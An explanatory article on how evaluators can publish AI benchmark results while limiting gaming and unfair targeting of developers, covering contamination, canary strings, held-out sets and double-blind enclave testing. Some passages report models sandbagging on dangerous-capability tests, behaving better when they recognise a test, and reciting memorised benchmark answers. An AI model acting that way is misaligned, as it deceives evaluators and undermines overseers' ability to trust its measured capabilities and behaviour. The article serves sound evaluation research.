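# Publishing AI evaluation results so they resist benchmark gaming and the targeting of individual developers

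## What an evaluation report gives away, and to whom

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. The evaluator is the government institute, nonprofit, company or university group that runs the test and reports the result. The developer is the company or group that built the model. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that evaluators can give different models the same test. Each question or task is an item.

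*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how benchmark results reach buyers, who use scores as a stand-in for abilities they cannot assess themselves, investors, who favor developers with high scores, and regulators and the press. Developers therefore have reason to want higher scores even if their models get no better, and a competitor or critic may want a particular company's low score made public. Evaluators have to consider both incentives when deciding how much to publish.

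### From items to a published score

In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells outside testers to first write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure. They should then choose test items, decide how to present them to the model, run the test and score the answers.

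For example, the research group Epoch AI has described in detail a run of GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. The evaluator puts each question and its four possible answers into a prompt template with standing instructions, such as to think step by step and finish with a single letter. The evaluator also picks settings like the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. One program sends the prompt to the model, usually on a company's servers, and another looks for the letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of the 198 questions that the model gets right. Because the model's answers can vary between runs, evaluators usually repeat the whole run 8 to 32 times and average the scores.

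When an item has no single correct letter, a second language model often marks the answer using a written rubric, and the network wants people to check a sample of its marks. The transcript is the full record of what the tested model was asked and what it did. For an AI agent, a model that works through a long task with tools such as a web browser, the transcript can list hundreds of steps.

Small choices in how an evaluation is run can change the result. When Epoch AI gave one open model the GPQA-Diamond questions under different prompts and temperatures, its average score ranged from 74 to 80 percent, though with so few questions chance alone could explain that spread. Agents' scores vary more. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public Python projects, changing the scaffold (the software that supplies an agent with its tools and instructions) shifted GPT-5's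 score by up to 11 percent and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Two honest evaluators can therefore publish quite different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and a reader who has only the scores will not know why.

### What a report can disclose

The last step is the report. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who build AI into other products among the readers of such reports. These readers do not all need the same information. A report can include the test content (items, answers and scoring details) without the test design (what the test aims to measure and the evidence that it does so), or the design without the content. It can also include several kinds of information about the model and its results.

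| What the report discloses | What a developer could do with it | What others could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Train on them, or on thousands of imitations | Researchers can find faulty questions; a rival can pick out the few that embarrass a competitor |
| Answers and scoring rules | Train the model to give the expected answer in the form the scorer rewards | Researchers can re-mark the test; a company's lawyers can dispute a mark |
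| Transcripts | See where the model went wrong, and recover the items from the record | Journalists can quote the worst reply; litigants can offer it as evidence |
| Item-level scores | Work out which failures to train away | Buyers can look up cases like their own; a rival can advertise the subset on which it wins |
| Total scores | Try many versions of a model and keep the best scorer | Anyone can rank the models |
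| Test design | Write practice material in the same style | Buyers and regulators can judge whether the test bears on their question |
| Model identity | Learn which competitor to beat | Anyone can attach a result to a company |
| Dates | Prepare a model for the next round | Researchers can compare items from before and after the model's training; readers can guess at an unnamed model from its release date |

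The evidence is plainest for test items and answers. SWE-bench Verified took its problems from public code, where the human-written fixes were also public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's identification number. The presence of test material in a model's training data is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally because developers train on huge quantities of public text and code.

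Scores can be inflated even when the test items are secret. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) lists five ways this can happen, and a secret test set prevents one of them. Another is that a model learns the test's style. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone renames the characters, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause, which suggests that they had learned the pattern of such problems more than the reasoning. A developer who knows only a test's format can still produce practice material for it.

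Item-level scores also help a developer work out much of what to train a model on next. *TRACE* (2026) ran an automated analysis of a model's benchmark failures ten times and kept finding the same four missing skills. A small set of such gaps accounted for much of what the model got wrong. Training on artificial exercises for the missing skills then raised scores more than training on general-purpose data did.

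Dates seem harmless to publish, and they mostly help people who check the results. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model regularly solved the easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones. Without the dates, the investigators would have seen only an unremarkable average, with no sign of memorisation.

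### Gaming and targeting

Gaming means raising a score without raising the ability or safety that the score is meant to measure. Developers do this by training on the test items, tuning a model to their style, or testing many versions and reporting the best. Angulo and colleagues compare two students who both get 92 percent in an exam, one by working through every question and the other by having seen the answer key.

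Targeting means using a published result to single out one developer for ranking, pressure or penalty, whether or not the developer deserves it. A rival's sales staff, a journalist, a litigant, a buyer or a government can all use a result this way.

The same report can enable both benchmark gaming and the targeting of developers, but withholding the details that enable one may not prevent the other. In an invented example, a university group tests three medical chatbots on 300 questions about drugs that are dangerous in combination. Alder's chatbot gets 91 percent right, Birch's 88 and Cedar's 64. To spare Cedar, the group calls the products Model A, Model B and Model C, but it publishes all the questions with their answers. Cedar's engineers download the file and train their chatbot on it. A year later the chatbot scores 97 percent but still misses dangerous combinations that were never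 on the list. Hiding the product names didn't prevent this because the engineers needed only the questions and answers.

If the group had kept the questions private but published the names, Cedar could not have trained on the questions. Alder's sales staff could still have shown the table to every hospital in the country, and a newspaper could still have put the 64 percent in a headline, because neither would have needed the questions to do so.

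Cedar could also use the report legitimately. If the report shows that the chatbot is weak on blood thinners, Cedar's engineers could collect better material on the subject and train on that. The score would rise and patients would be safer. Fixing weaknesses that a test reveals is one of the main reasons to test. An evaluator can distinguish this from gaming by measuring whether the gain carries over to questions outside the test.

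In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on SWE-bench-style problems makes a model a better programmer. A single project, Django, supplies 46 percent of SWE-bench Verified. They built three other kinds of task from Django's code: writing a missing function, finishing a half-written one and repairing a broken one. If the training improved programming in general, it should help with these tasks too. Publicly released models with that training showed limited gains or none, either on these tasks or on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of self-contained programming problems. These were fairly small open models, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that the leading models, which improve on a wide range of benchmarks at once, offer better evidence of real progress. The experiment does show that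 a model can score higher without becoming a better programmer. The same method can be used to check whether the exercises in *TRACE* repair a model or only prepare it for one test.

It is still unclear how common gaming is. *NitiBench+* (2026), which presents a benchmark of Thai legal questions, cites a private rebuild of a public arithmetic test on which several model families did up to 13 percent worse than on the original. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said of the company's Llama 4 models that the "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which searched for gaming statistically across many benchmarks, found little sign of it. It estimated models' abilities once from benchmarks that developers seemed to optimise for and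 once from the rest, and the difference was not much larger than random splits of the benchmarks would produce. This is some reason to doubt that gaming drives the overall rise in scores, but it does not rule out gaming in any individual model, and a developer who tuned for benchmarks in both groups would probably go undetected.

Targeting a developer can be fair, depending on whether the evaluation result supports the use someone makes of it. A chatbot that misses a third of dangerous drug combinations is a poor product, and a hospital may be right to drop Cedar for that reason. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols, and a regulator cannot enforce that duty against a developer identified only as "Model C".

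A small gap between two scores is often weak evidence that one model is better. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. On other questions of the same kind, its score could plausibly fall between 74 and 89 percent. The same calculation gives a rival with 87 right a range of about 79 to 92 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the scores would give very little support to an advertisement announcing a winner. Claims also become broader as people repeat them. Shibaev and colleagues traced one from a set of coding scores for the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder to an outside blog post declaring that Chinese models were "winning". The post based this on a SWE-bench score of 67 percent, against 54.6 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Epoch AI found differences of about that size from changing the scaffold.

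OpenAI's report on SWE-bench Verified falls somewhere in between. OpenAI published transcripts of two competitors' models, which it named, reciting test answers. The report is hard to dismiss as an attack because OpenAI also published the same kind of evidence against its own model and said it had first noticed the problem there.

Fear of being targeted can also lead developers to game evaluations by making a model look less capable than it is. Eriksson and colleagues describe this practice, called sandbagging, and give avoiding regulation as one motive. Researchers have prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their scores on tests of harmless ones.

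### The cost of withholding

Outsiders cannot check what an evaluator withholds, which is the main objection to secrecy of every kind. For example, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) re-examines a well-known set of 1,000 logic puzzles, about which animals are afraid of which, that were supposed to test deduction. The models' item-level results fell into three clusters that largely matched the puzzles' answers, with "wolf" in one, "sheep" in another, and "mouse" or "cat" in the third. Part of what looked like skill at deduction may have been a bias towards particular animals, which a total score could not have revealed.

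Secrecy can also protect the gaming it is meant to prevent. Eriksson and colleagues say gaming persists partly because people seldom reproduce results, and they cite a review of 24 leading benchmarks in which only four supplied the scripts needed to do so. Another argument for item-level release is that developers can filter test items out of their training data only if they know what the items are. Evaluators can still keep a held-out set of unpublished items to test models on material they have not seen.

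*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual grammar and translation benchmark, tries to limit what it gives away. It withholds the live items, their answers and the scoring details, but publishes the method, the results and about ten to twenty sample grammar items per language. Readers can learn what kind of test it is, but they have to trust that each answer in the key is correct.

Leaving out the developer's name also makes a report harder to check, though this is easier to overlook. An outsider who has every test item still cannot rerun the test on a model that the report does not identify. The AAIMES Network asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can allow for bias, but readers cannot look into that relationship independently if they do not know who the developer is.

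## Deciding how much of the test to publish

An evaluator who worries about gaming has several options, from most to least open: publish the whole test, publish the questions without the answers, publish part of the test and hold out the rest, publish a few sample items that never count towards a score, or keep every item private. The evaluator can explain the test design fully under any of these options.

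### Publishing everything

HELM, a Stanford University benchmark suite covering 42 scenarios from summarising to writing code, is almost fully open. Truong, Wang and colleagues report in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that its makers publish the prompts, the models' answers, the scoring scripts and the known limitations. They withhold little beyond some medical items that could expose patients' data. Supporters of full openness argue that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favours whoever has access to it. They would handle contamination by continually adding new items.

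SWE-bench Verified shows how a public benchmark can lose its value. OpenAI, which had put the benchmark together in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had software engineers audit 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found that 59.4 percent of these problems had faulty tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. For example, one problem's tests look for a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a sound fix that uses another name fails.

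Those faulty problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score about 84 percent, so the best models had little room left for genuine improvement. But a model that has seen the original fix can still pass the faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the Django project, has tests that require a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much a model had been exposed to the benchmark in training. It did not estimate how many points this contamination had added to any model's score, and the faulty tests also made scores less reliable. Making the benchmark public also helped, because anyone repeating the audit could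 read the same problems and tests.

Agents with web access can exploit a public test without having trained on it. BrowseComp is a public benchmark of questions that an agent must answer by searching the web, and some of its answers have leaked onto web pages. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes its tests of the model, Anthropic reported that a check had flagged 11 answers reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Anthropic could measure this small effect only because it had kept and searched the transcripts.

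An evaluator who has already published the whole test can still look for contamination. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that places other items from the same benchmark in front of a question and measures how the model's confidence changes. The added items usually raise the model's confidence if it has not seen the benchmark, but they can lower it if the benchmark was in the training data, because they disrupt what the model has memorised.

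### Canary strings

The easiest precaution for a public test is a canary string, a long, unique sequence of characters that the evaluator puts in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and drop any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularised the idea in 2022. Many later benchmarks reused the BIG-bench string so that developers already filtering for it would also remove the new benchmark, even if they had never heard of it.

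The string also helps detect whether a model trained on documents that contain it. Nobody could guess the string, so a model that reproduces it has almost certainly trained on such a document. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that the BIG-bench string has turned up in models including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This does not prove that the models trained on test items, because people also paste the string into blog posts about benchmarks.

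Canary strings work only if developers filter for them. Google instead removes text that includes known benchmark questions, which catches copied questions even without the string. That method can miss a page that discusses the answers without quoting the questions, but a developer could easily use both methods. The case of Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to explain, since Anthropic's public statements suggest that it does filter by canary string. Paraphrases and translations also usually lose the string. OpenAI recommends that evaluators also password-protect published test files, which keeps out web scrapers but doesn't stop people from reposting the contents.

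### Publishing the questions without the answers

Outsiders can still use a test after the evaluator withholds the answers if they can score it without them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, asked 12 models to write unit tests, short programs that check whether a piece of code works. They published the 3,909 Python functions to be tested and the models' results, but not the reference tests. An outsider can still score a new model by running the tests it writes on each function and measuring, for instance, what share of the function's statements they reach. If the evaluator withheld the key to a multiple-choice test, only the evaluator could mark it.

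If the answer key is withheld, a determined developer can still have a strong model or paid experts answer the questions, then train on those answers. Withholding the key therefore prevents developers from copying the official answers but not from training on the exact questions.

Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, in *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers*, propose publishing an answer key that hides the true answers and exposes models that have memorised the key. The evaluator takes a question such as "What is 3 times 6?" and tells the model to randomly add 1 to the answer or subtract 1 from it. Both 19 and 17 are now correct. The evaluator picks one at random, say 19, and publishes it as the key. On a harder question, a reader who saw only the 19 could not tell whether the true answer was 18 or 20.

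A model that multiplies perfectly but has never seen the key will match it about half the time, even if the model always adds 1, because the evaluator chose each answer in the key at random. Ability alone therefore can't be expected to earn more than 50 percent, or 1/k if each question has k equally likely answers. A model trained on the published key will tend to repeat the recorded answers, so it can score above that ceiling.

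Suppose a model scores 56 percent on 1,000 such items. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation in a score, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the expected score and n is the number of items. Here p is 0.5 and n is 1,000, so the standard error is 1.58 percentage points. The model's score is 6 points, or about 3.8 standard errors, above the 50 percent ceiling. A model that had never seen the key would score that high less than once in 10,000 tries, so the evaluator has strong evidence of contamination.

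The test still measures ability. Ishida and colleagues found that the altered benchmarks ranked models almost as the originals did, with a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical order. An evaluator can estimate a model's score on the original questions by dividing its altered score by the ceiling, so with a ceiling of 50 percent, a score of 40 percent becomes 80. Dividing also magnifies chance variation. On 1,000 items, the 80 percent estimate has a standard error of about 3.1 points, compared with 1.3 on the original test.

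The method is worst at catching contamination in weaker models. Suppose a model could solve 60 percent of the questions unaided and has memorised a quarter of the key. It gets the memorised quarter right and matches the key on 30 percent of the rest, for a total of 47.5 percent. That is under the 50 percent ceiling, so the evaluator gets no warning, and dividing by the ceiling gives an estimated ability of 95 percent. A model that could solve 90 percent of the questions would cross the ceiling after memorising about a tenth of the key. If a developer ignored the published key and trained a model on answers worked out from the questions, the model would not cross the ceiling at all.

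Adding more valid answers lowers the ceiling, to 25 percent with four. The evaluator can then usually detect contamination after the model has made fewer passes through the leaked data, but differences in ability become harder to see. Ishida and colleagues also detected contamination when they trained models on translations of the test, and detection was easier when the languages were similar. If an evaluator doesn't mind revealing the true answers, the model can give its real answer followed by a randomly chosen word, such as "apple" or "orange". This would also work for questions whose answers aren't numbers.

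### Encoded questions and freshly generated items

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing a test's answers but disguising its questions. When a language model reads a prompt, it converts each token (a word or piece of a word) into lists of numbers. It stores some of these in a key-value cache so that it does not have to process the whole prompt again for every word it writes. To continue from a prompt, a model needs only this cache and one further list of numbers for the last token. To train a model, however, a developer needs the tokens themselves to calculate how well the model predicted each one. Test makers would therefore release the cache and the extra list without the text, so that people could test models on the questions but not train on them.

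Each model represents text with its own internal numbers, so the evaluator would encode the questions with one widely used "anchor" model, and others would translate the encoded questions for their own models. Al-Lawati and colleagues base this proposal on studies in which researchers joined parts of separately trained networks with a simple linear layer and lost little performance. Nobody has yet shown that translated questions would give fair scores across language models.

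It is also doubtful that the scheme would keep the question secret. In the first layer of a standard model, the stored key for a token depends only on that token and its position. Anyone with a copy of the anchor model could compute the first-layer keys for its whole vocabulary and recover the question by matching them to the stored keys. The scheme would need to disguise that layer before an evaluator could rely on the scheme.

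Another approach is to generate new items for every test. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) uses Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A program can produce any number of texts to encode or decode, all requiring the same skills. In December 2024, GPT-4o got 82 percent right on ordinary English with a shift of 3, 40 percent on ordinary English with a shift of 6, and 16 percent on nonsense words with a shift of 3. Musawi and Lu blame contamination, since examples with a shift of 3 are much more common online. We can't infer much about current models from these results, but they show how an evaluator can vary a task to separate memory from skill.

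Few subjects allow this. For medical advice or legal reasoning, people have to write and check new items, and nobody can be sure that this year's are as hard as last year's. Benchmarks that use recent material also depend on the developer not having trained on it, and outsiders usually cannot tell when training stopped.

### Holding part of the test back

In its 2026 post for the AAIMES Network, the Canadian AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to be as transparent as they can by default, but not to share test sets in full. A held-out set provides at least one uncontaminated measurement and acts as a control for the published part. The institute considers neutral third parties well suited to keeping such sets.

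Say an evaluator writes 1,000 items, keeps back 200 at random and publishes the other 800. A year later, a new model gets 82 percent of the public items right and 74 percent of the held-out ones. The standard errors are 1.36 points for the public score and 3.10 for the held-out score. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.4 points, so the 8-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 2 percent of the time. This is fair evidence against one model that the evaluator already suspected, but an evaluator who checks 50 clean models should expect to find about one such gap.

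The gap could also have other causes:

- The held-out items may be harder. This is likely if the evaluator wrote them later or chose them by hand.
- Outsiders may have found faults in the public items and had them corrected, while similar faults remain in the private ones.
- The evaluator may have adjusted the prompts while looking at the public items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing.
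- Many items may come from a few sources, as with the Django problems in SWE-bench Verified. The scores then vary more than the formula suggests.

Huang and colleagues sorted functions by whether their tests had already appeared in a public code collection. Functions without public tests went into the main benchmark, and those with public tests went into a second set. On average, the models' tests reached 45 percent of the statements in the main set and 55 percent in the second. Memorisation probably explains some of the difference, but code with published tests may also be easier to test.

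A random split removes most of the differences between the two sets. An evaluator can check for any that remain by testing an older model whose training ended before the public items came out. If the older model scores about the same on both sets, the sets are probably equally hard, and the new model's gap needs another explanation. If the older model shows the same 8-point gap, the new model's gap probably comes from a difference in difficulty rather than gaming.

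Evaluators are still debating how much of a test to withhold, according to the AAIMES Network post. It adds that withholding a small part does little to reduce contamination, because developers can use the published items to generate similar training material. Such training could raise scores on the published and withheld items together, leaving no gap between them to detect. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that keeping questions, answers or both private lowers the risk, but it doesn't say how much to withhold. It does suggest using 20 to 30 percent of items for the final evaluation and most of the rest for adjusting prompts, but that split is meant to stop evaluators from tuning to their own test, not to guide publication.

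Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set, so the number of held-out items matters more than the percentage. If the evaluator had held back only 50 of the 1,000 items, the same 8-point gap would have been 1.3 standard errors, which is almost no evidence of a real difference. With 500 held back, it would have been 3.1.

### Private items and public design

Some evaluators publish only examples that they never use to score models, as *M-GATE* does. A developer gains nothing by memorising these examples, though they reveal the style of the test. For tests about weapons or cyberattacks, even real samples may be unsafe to release. The Canadian institute suggests instead explaining how the evaluator built and checked the items, and perhaps adding invented examples.

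Truong and colleagues argue that evaluators should keep all test content private and make all test design public. Secret items prevent developers from training on the answers, and a public design lets outsiders judge whether the score means what the evaluator says it means. They compare five tests with this ideal:

| Test | Content | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, the US college admission test | Live questions are secret | Detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Relies partly on people's limited memory |
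| NIST's face recognition tests | Image sets are secret, often even after the test | Published protocols, error measures and detailed reports | Outsiders learn little about the specific tasks |
| SEAL, from the data company Scale AI | Questions and thresholds are secret | General method and broad subjects are public | Outsiders cannot reproduce the results |
| Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two unnamed models | Users keep writing new prompts; the ranking formula is public | Mostly open | Developers can optimise for the voting and the formula |
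| HELM | Public | Fully documented | Models may have trained on the items |

The SAT comes closest to what evaluators want, but students cannot memorize a whole exam, whereas a company that hosts a model can record every question an evaluator sends it. NIST's tests are perhaps the more useful precedent, because companies submit products to NIST, a government agency, and mostly accept the results without seeing the test images.

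Scoring rules don't fall clearly under either content or design, which weakens the argument for publishing a test's design while keeping its content private. Truong and colleagues count the rules for marking answers and combining scores as private content, but elsewhere they list scoring criteria and methods among the things to publish. The AAIMES Network post recommends that evaluators disclose the scoring formula and any rubric that human or AI markers use. Readers can hardly interpret a safety grade without knowing the criteria behind it. One workable compromise is to publish the general rubric and keep the marking notes for individual items private.

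#### What game theory says about secrecy

Truong and colleagues also draw on economics and computer science. They treat evaluation as a game in which the evaluator first chooses a scoring rule, and the developer then spends resources changing its model to earn a better score. The change may be a real improvement or only gaming.

Several results support keeping part of the scoring rule uncertain. Braverman and Garg showed in 2020 that a classifier needs some randomness to be as efficient as possible, where efficiency is its accuracy minus what people spend on changing themselves to suit it. An evaluator can add this randomness by drawing different hidden items for each test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied a grader who announces two possible ways of weighting several measures of performance and says that one will be chosen at random. The people being graded have to spread their effort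 over all the measures. This can work better than any fully open scheme if they dislike risk and know better than the grader which measures they find easy. An evaluator could do the same with the parts of a benchmark, for instance by choosing the weights after developers have submitted their models.

Other results count against secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) found that hiding a rule can make a classifier less accurate, particularly when the grader doesn't know what people think the rule is. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) showed that people can pool their results to work out a hidden rule, which advantages groups with better information. In AI testing, that would favour companies able to share their results with each other.

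These models mostly concern individuals facing an automated decision, so they apply to AI companies only by analogy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that openness can be better if developers respond by improving their AI models. The results support regularly changing the hidden items more than keeping one set secret for years, because developers can gradually infer a fixed set's contents from its scores.

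#### Private tests and trust

Readers have to trust the results of private tests, which is riskier when the evaluator is a business. A company that sells access to its test, or advice on how to do well in it, might shape the test to suit paying clients, perhaps without intending to. Truong and colleagues raise a related concern about Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers and also ranks their models. If the same specialists write both the training material and the test, a client's model may have been trained on similar tasks even if no test item leaked.

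Publishing the design lets readers see whether the subject matter is sensible, but a test can match its published description and still favour one company through the choice of individual items. An outside auditor could check for that by reading the items under a confidentiality agreement. A government body or a university with no clients among the developers has less need for an auditor, though its questions can still be faulty.

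### Publishing tests of behaviour

Some evaluations have no answer key and instead record what a model does in an invented situation, such as an office where it has access to private email. Publishing the scenario can still spoil the test, because a later model may recognise it as a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic misalignment* experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested than when it stated that the situation was real. Anthropic released the methods so that other researchers could build on them, but this also makes them available as training data.

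The system card for Claude 4 (2025) gives the clearest evidence that published transcripts can affect a later model. Anthropic had earlier published the results of experiments in which a model was falsely told that a food company, Jones Foods, was involved in its training. About 150,000 transcripts from that work ended up in Claude Opus 4's training data, without the opening instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of the model then referred to Jones Foods unprompted and made up instructions like those in the experiments. Further training removed most of this behaviour, and small follow-up experiments suggested that the model's behaviour had not changed more widely. But Anthropic could no longer rely on tests related to the experiments for that model, and it began adding canary strings to the transcripts it published.

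By 2026, test recognition by models had become a serious problem for outside evaluators. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Rewriting a known scenario may not disguise it. In the open models examined in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the internal signals of test recognition remained after the researchers reworded the prompts.

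None of this shows how much of the problem comes from publication, because models can also notice that a situation is implausible or that the software around them looks like a test. They can also be wrong. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a model that often took ordinary conversations for tests. A method in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) could help separate the causes. The UK AI Security Institute took tasks from its staff's everyday use of a coding agent and ran them in the test software. If a model recognises even these as tests, the software is probably the cause. An evaluator could make similar comparisons before and after publishing a scenario, using models trained on either side of the publication date.

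Evaluators who publish behaviour tests can describe how they built the scenarios and how often each behaviour occurred, include a few excerpts with their full context, and share most transcripts only with researchers who ask. They should also report how often models mentioned being tested, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises. A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic makes this point about a 2026 set of case studies, for which it chose transcripts where the model never said it was in a test.

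Developers have to cooperate as well. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it uses canary strings to exclude public alignment test sets from training, and that it did not build close copies of its alignment tests to train on. It also warned that a developer who keeps adjusting a model's training and rerunning the same tests can fit the model to those tests without training on them.

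## Keeping the test secret while it is run, and proving the score

Running a secret test on a model can reveal the questions to the model's developer. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, and outsiders reach them through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The developer therefore receives every question as readable text. If the developer keeps a copy, the question can end up in later training data.

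This has probably happened often. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) examines 255 papers that tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to the summary in *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), 42 percent of them may have leaked test data, because the researchers used the models under terms that did not rule out training on users' input. This data came to about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. Even evaluators who mean to keep a test private can expose it by mistake. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) has about 50 private problems. Its team mostly used OpenAI's API, whose traffic OpenAI did not add to its training data, but early on ran some problems in the chat interface, whose conversations OpenAI did add.

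A model can memorize most of a test once the items are in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) counts the test items that recent models write out in full. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 percent. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given one problem, solved it, and then wrote out the next ones in order. HumanEval is public, so these models may not have picked it up through a server, but a private test would be just as useless after the same exposure.

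### Contracts, private machines and double-blind tests

The simplest protection is a contract in which the developer agrees not to log the evaluator's questions, or to delete them after answering. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write for Google that such arrangements have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. Evaluators have to take this claim on trust. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, say it is unclear whether anyone could verify that a developer had kept no data. The makers of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, plan for leaks by keeping a "semi-private" set for models behind company APIs. They tested OpenAI's o3 on that set and never sent it the fully private set.

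Evaluators avoid the problem if they run the model on their own machines. With an open model, they can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The AI Technology Evaluation programme, which NIST (2026) launched in July, asks developers to submit models to a closed government testbed. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, on controlling quantum dots, checking human genome variants and recognising emergencies in images, with between 641 and 10,000 trials each. In an older programme on detecting sabotaged models, NIST runs the submitted software on a virtual machine with no network access, so the software cannot send test data out.

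Developers of the most valuable models rarely agree to give outside evaluators a copy. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving readable copies of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. NIST's new programme opened with results for a single example model, which was open source, so it is not yet clear whether leading companies will take part.

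In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the items. Cryptography alone can achieve this, but for large models the realistic choice is a secure enclave, a machine whose hardware keeps its contents encrypted. Rajore and colleagues ran Llama2-7B, a small open model, on a 5,153-item language test. Each item took 0.053 seconds on an ordinary machine that both sides trusted, about 1 percent longer in an enclave, and 12.3 seconds with a cryptographic method that needed no trusted machine. At those speeds, the whole test would take under 5 minutes in the enclave and about 17.5 hours with cryptography. The cryptographic method also moved some 199,000 gigabytes between the parties' computers and required the developer to reveal the model's architecture.

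### The 2026 pilot

Google DeepMind announced on 27 August 2026 that it had taken part in the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The rehearsal used GPT-2, an old public model, and a few rows of a public biology dataset, so nothing was secret. In the 2026 evaluation, both the model and the prompts were confidential.

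| Participant | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and the code that runs it |
| Google Cloud | The enclave, with one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, and the service that verifies it |
| MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation | Prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, from a reserve that no model had ever processed |
| AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator | Ran the test with MLCommons' prompts and graded the answers |
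| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context |
| OpenMined, a nonprofit | PySyft, the software through which the parties submit, approve and run code |

On a normal cloud machine, the company that owns the hardware can in principle read whatever its customers are processing. An enclave's chips encrypt the working memory with a key that they create at start-up and destroy at shutdown. An engineer who pulled out the memory would find only scrambled data. The operating system also has no screen, keyboard or remote login. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

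1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test and gather the model, the prompts and the code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed record of the software it is running, and checks the record.
4. If their code has to fit together, they can exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to practise on.
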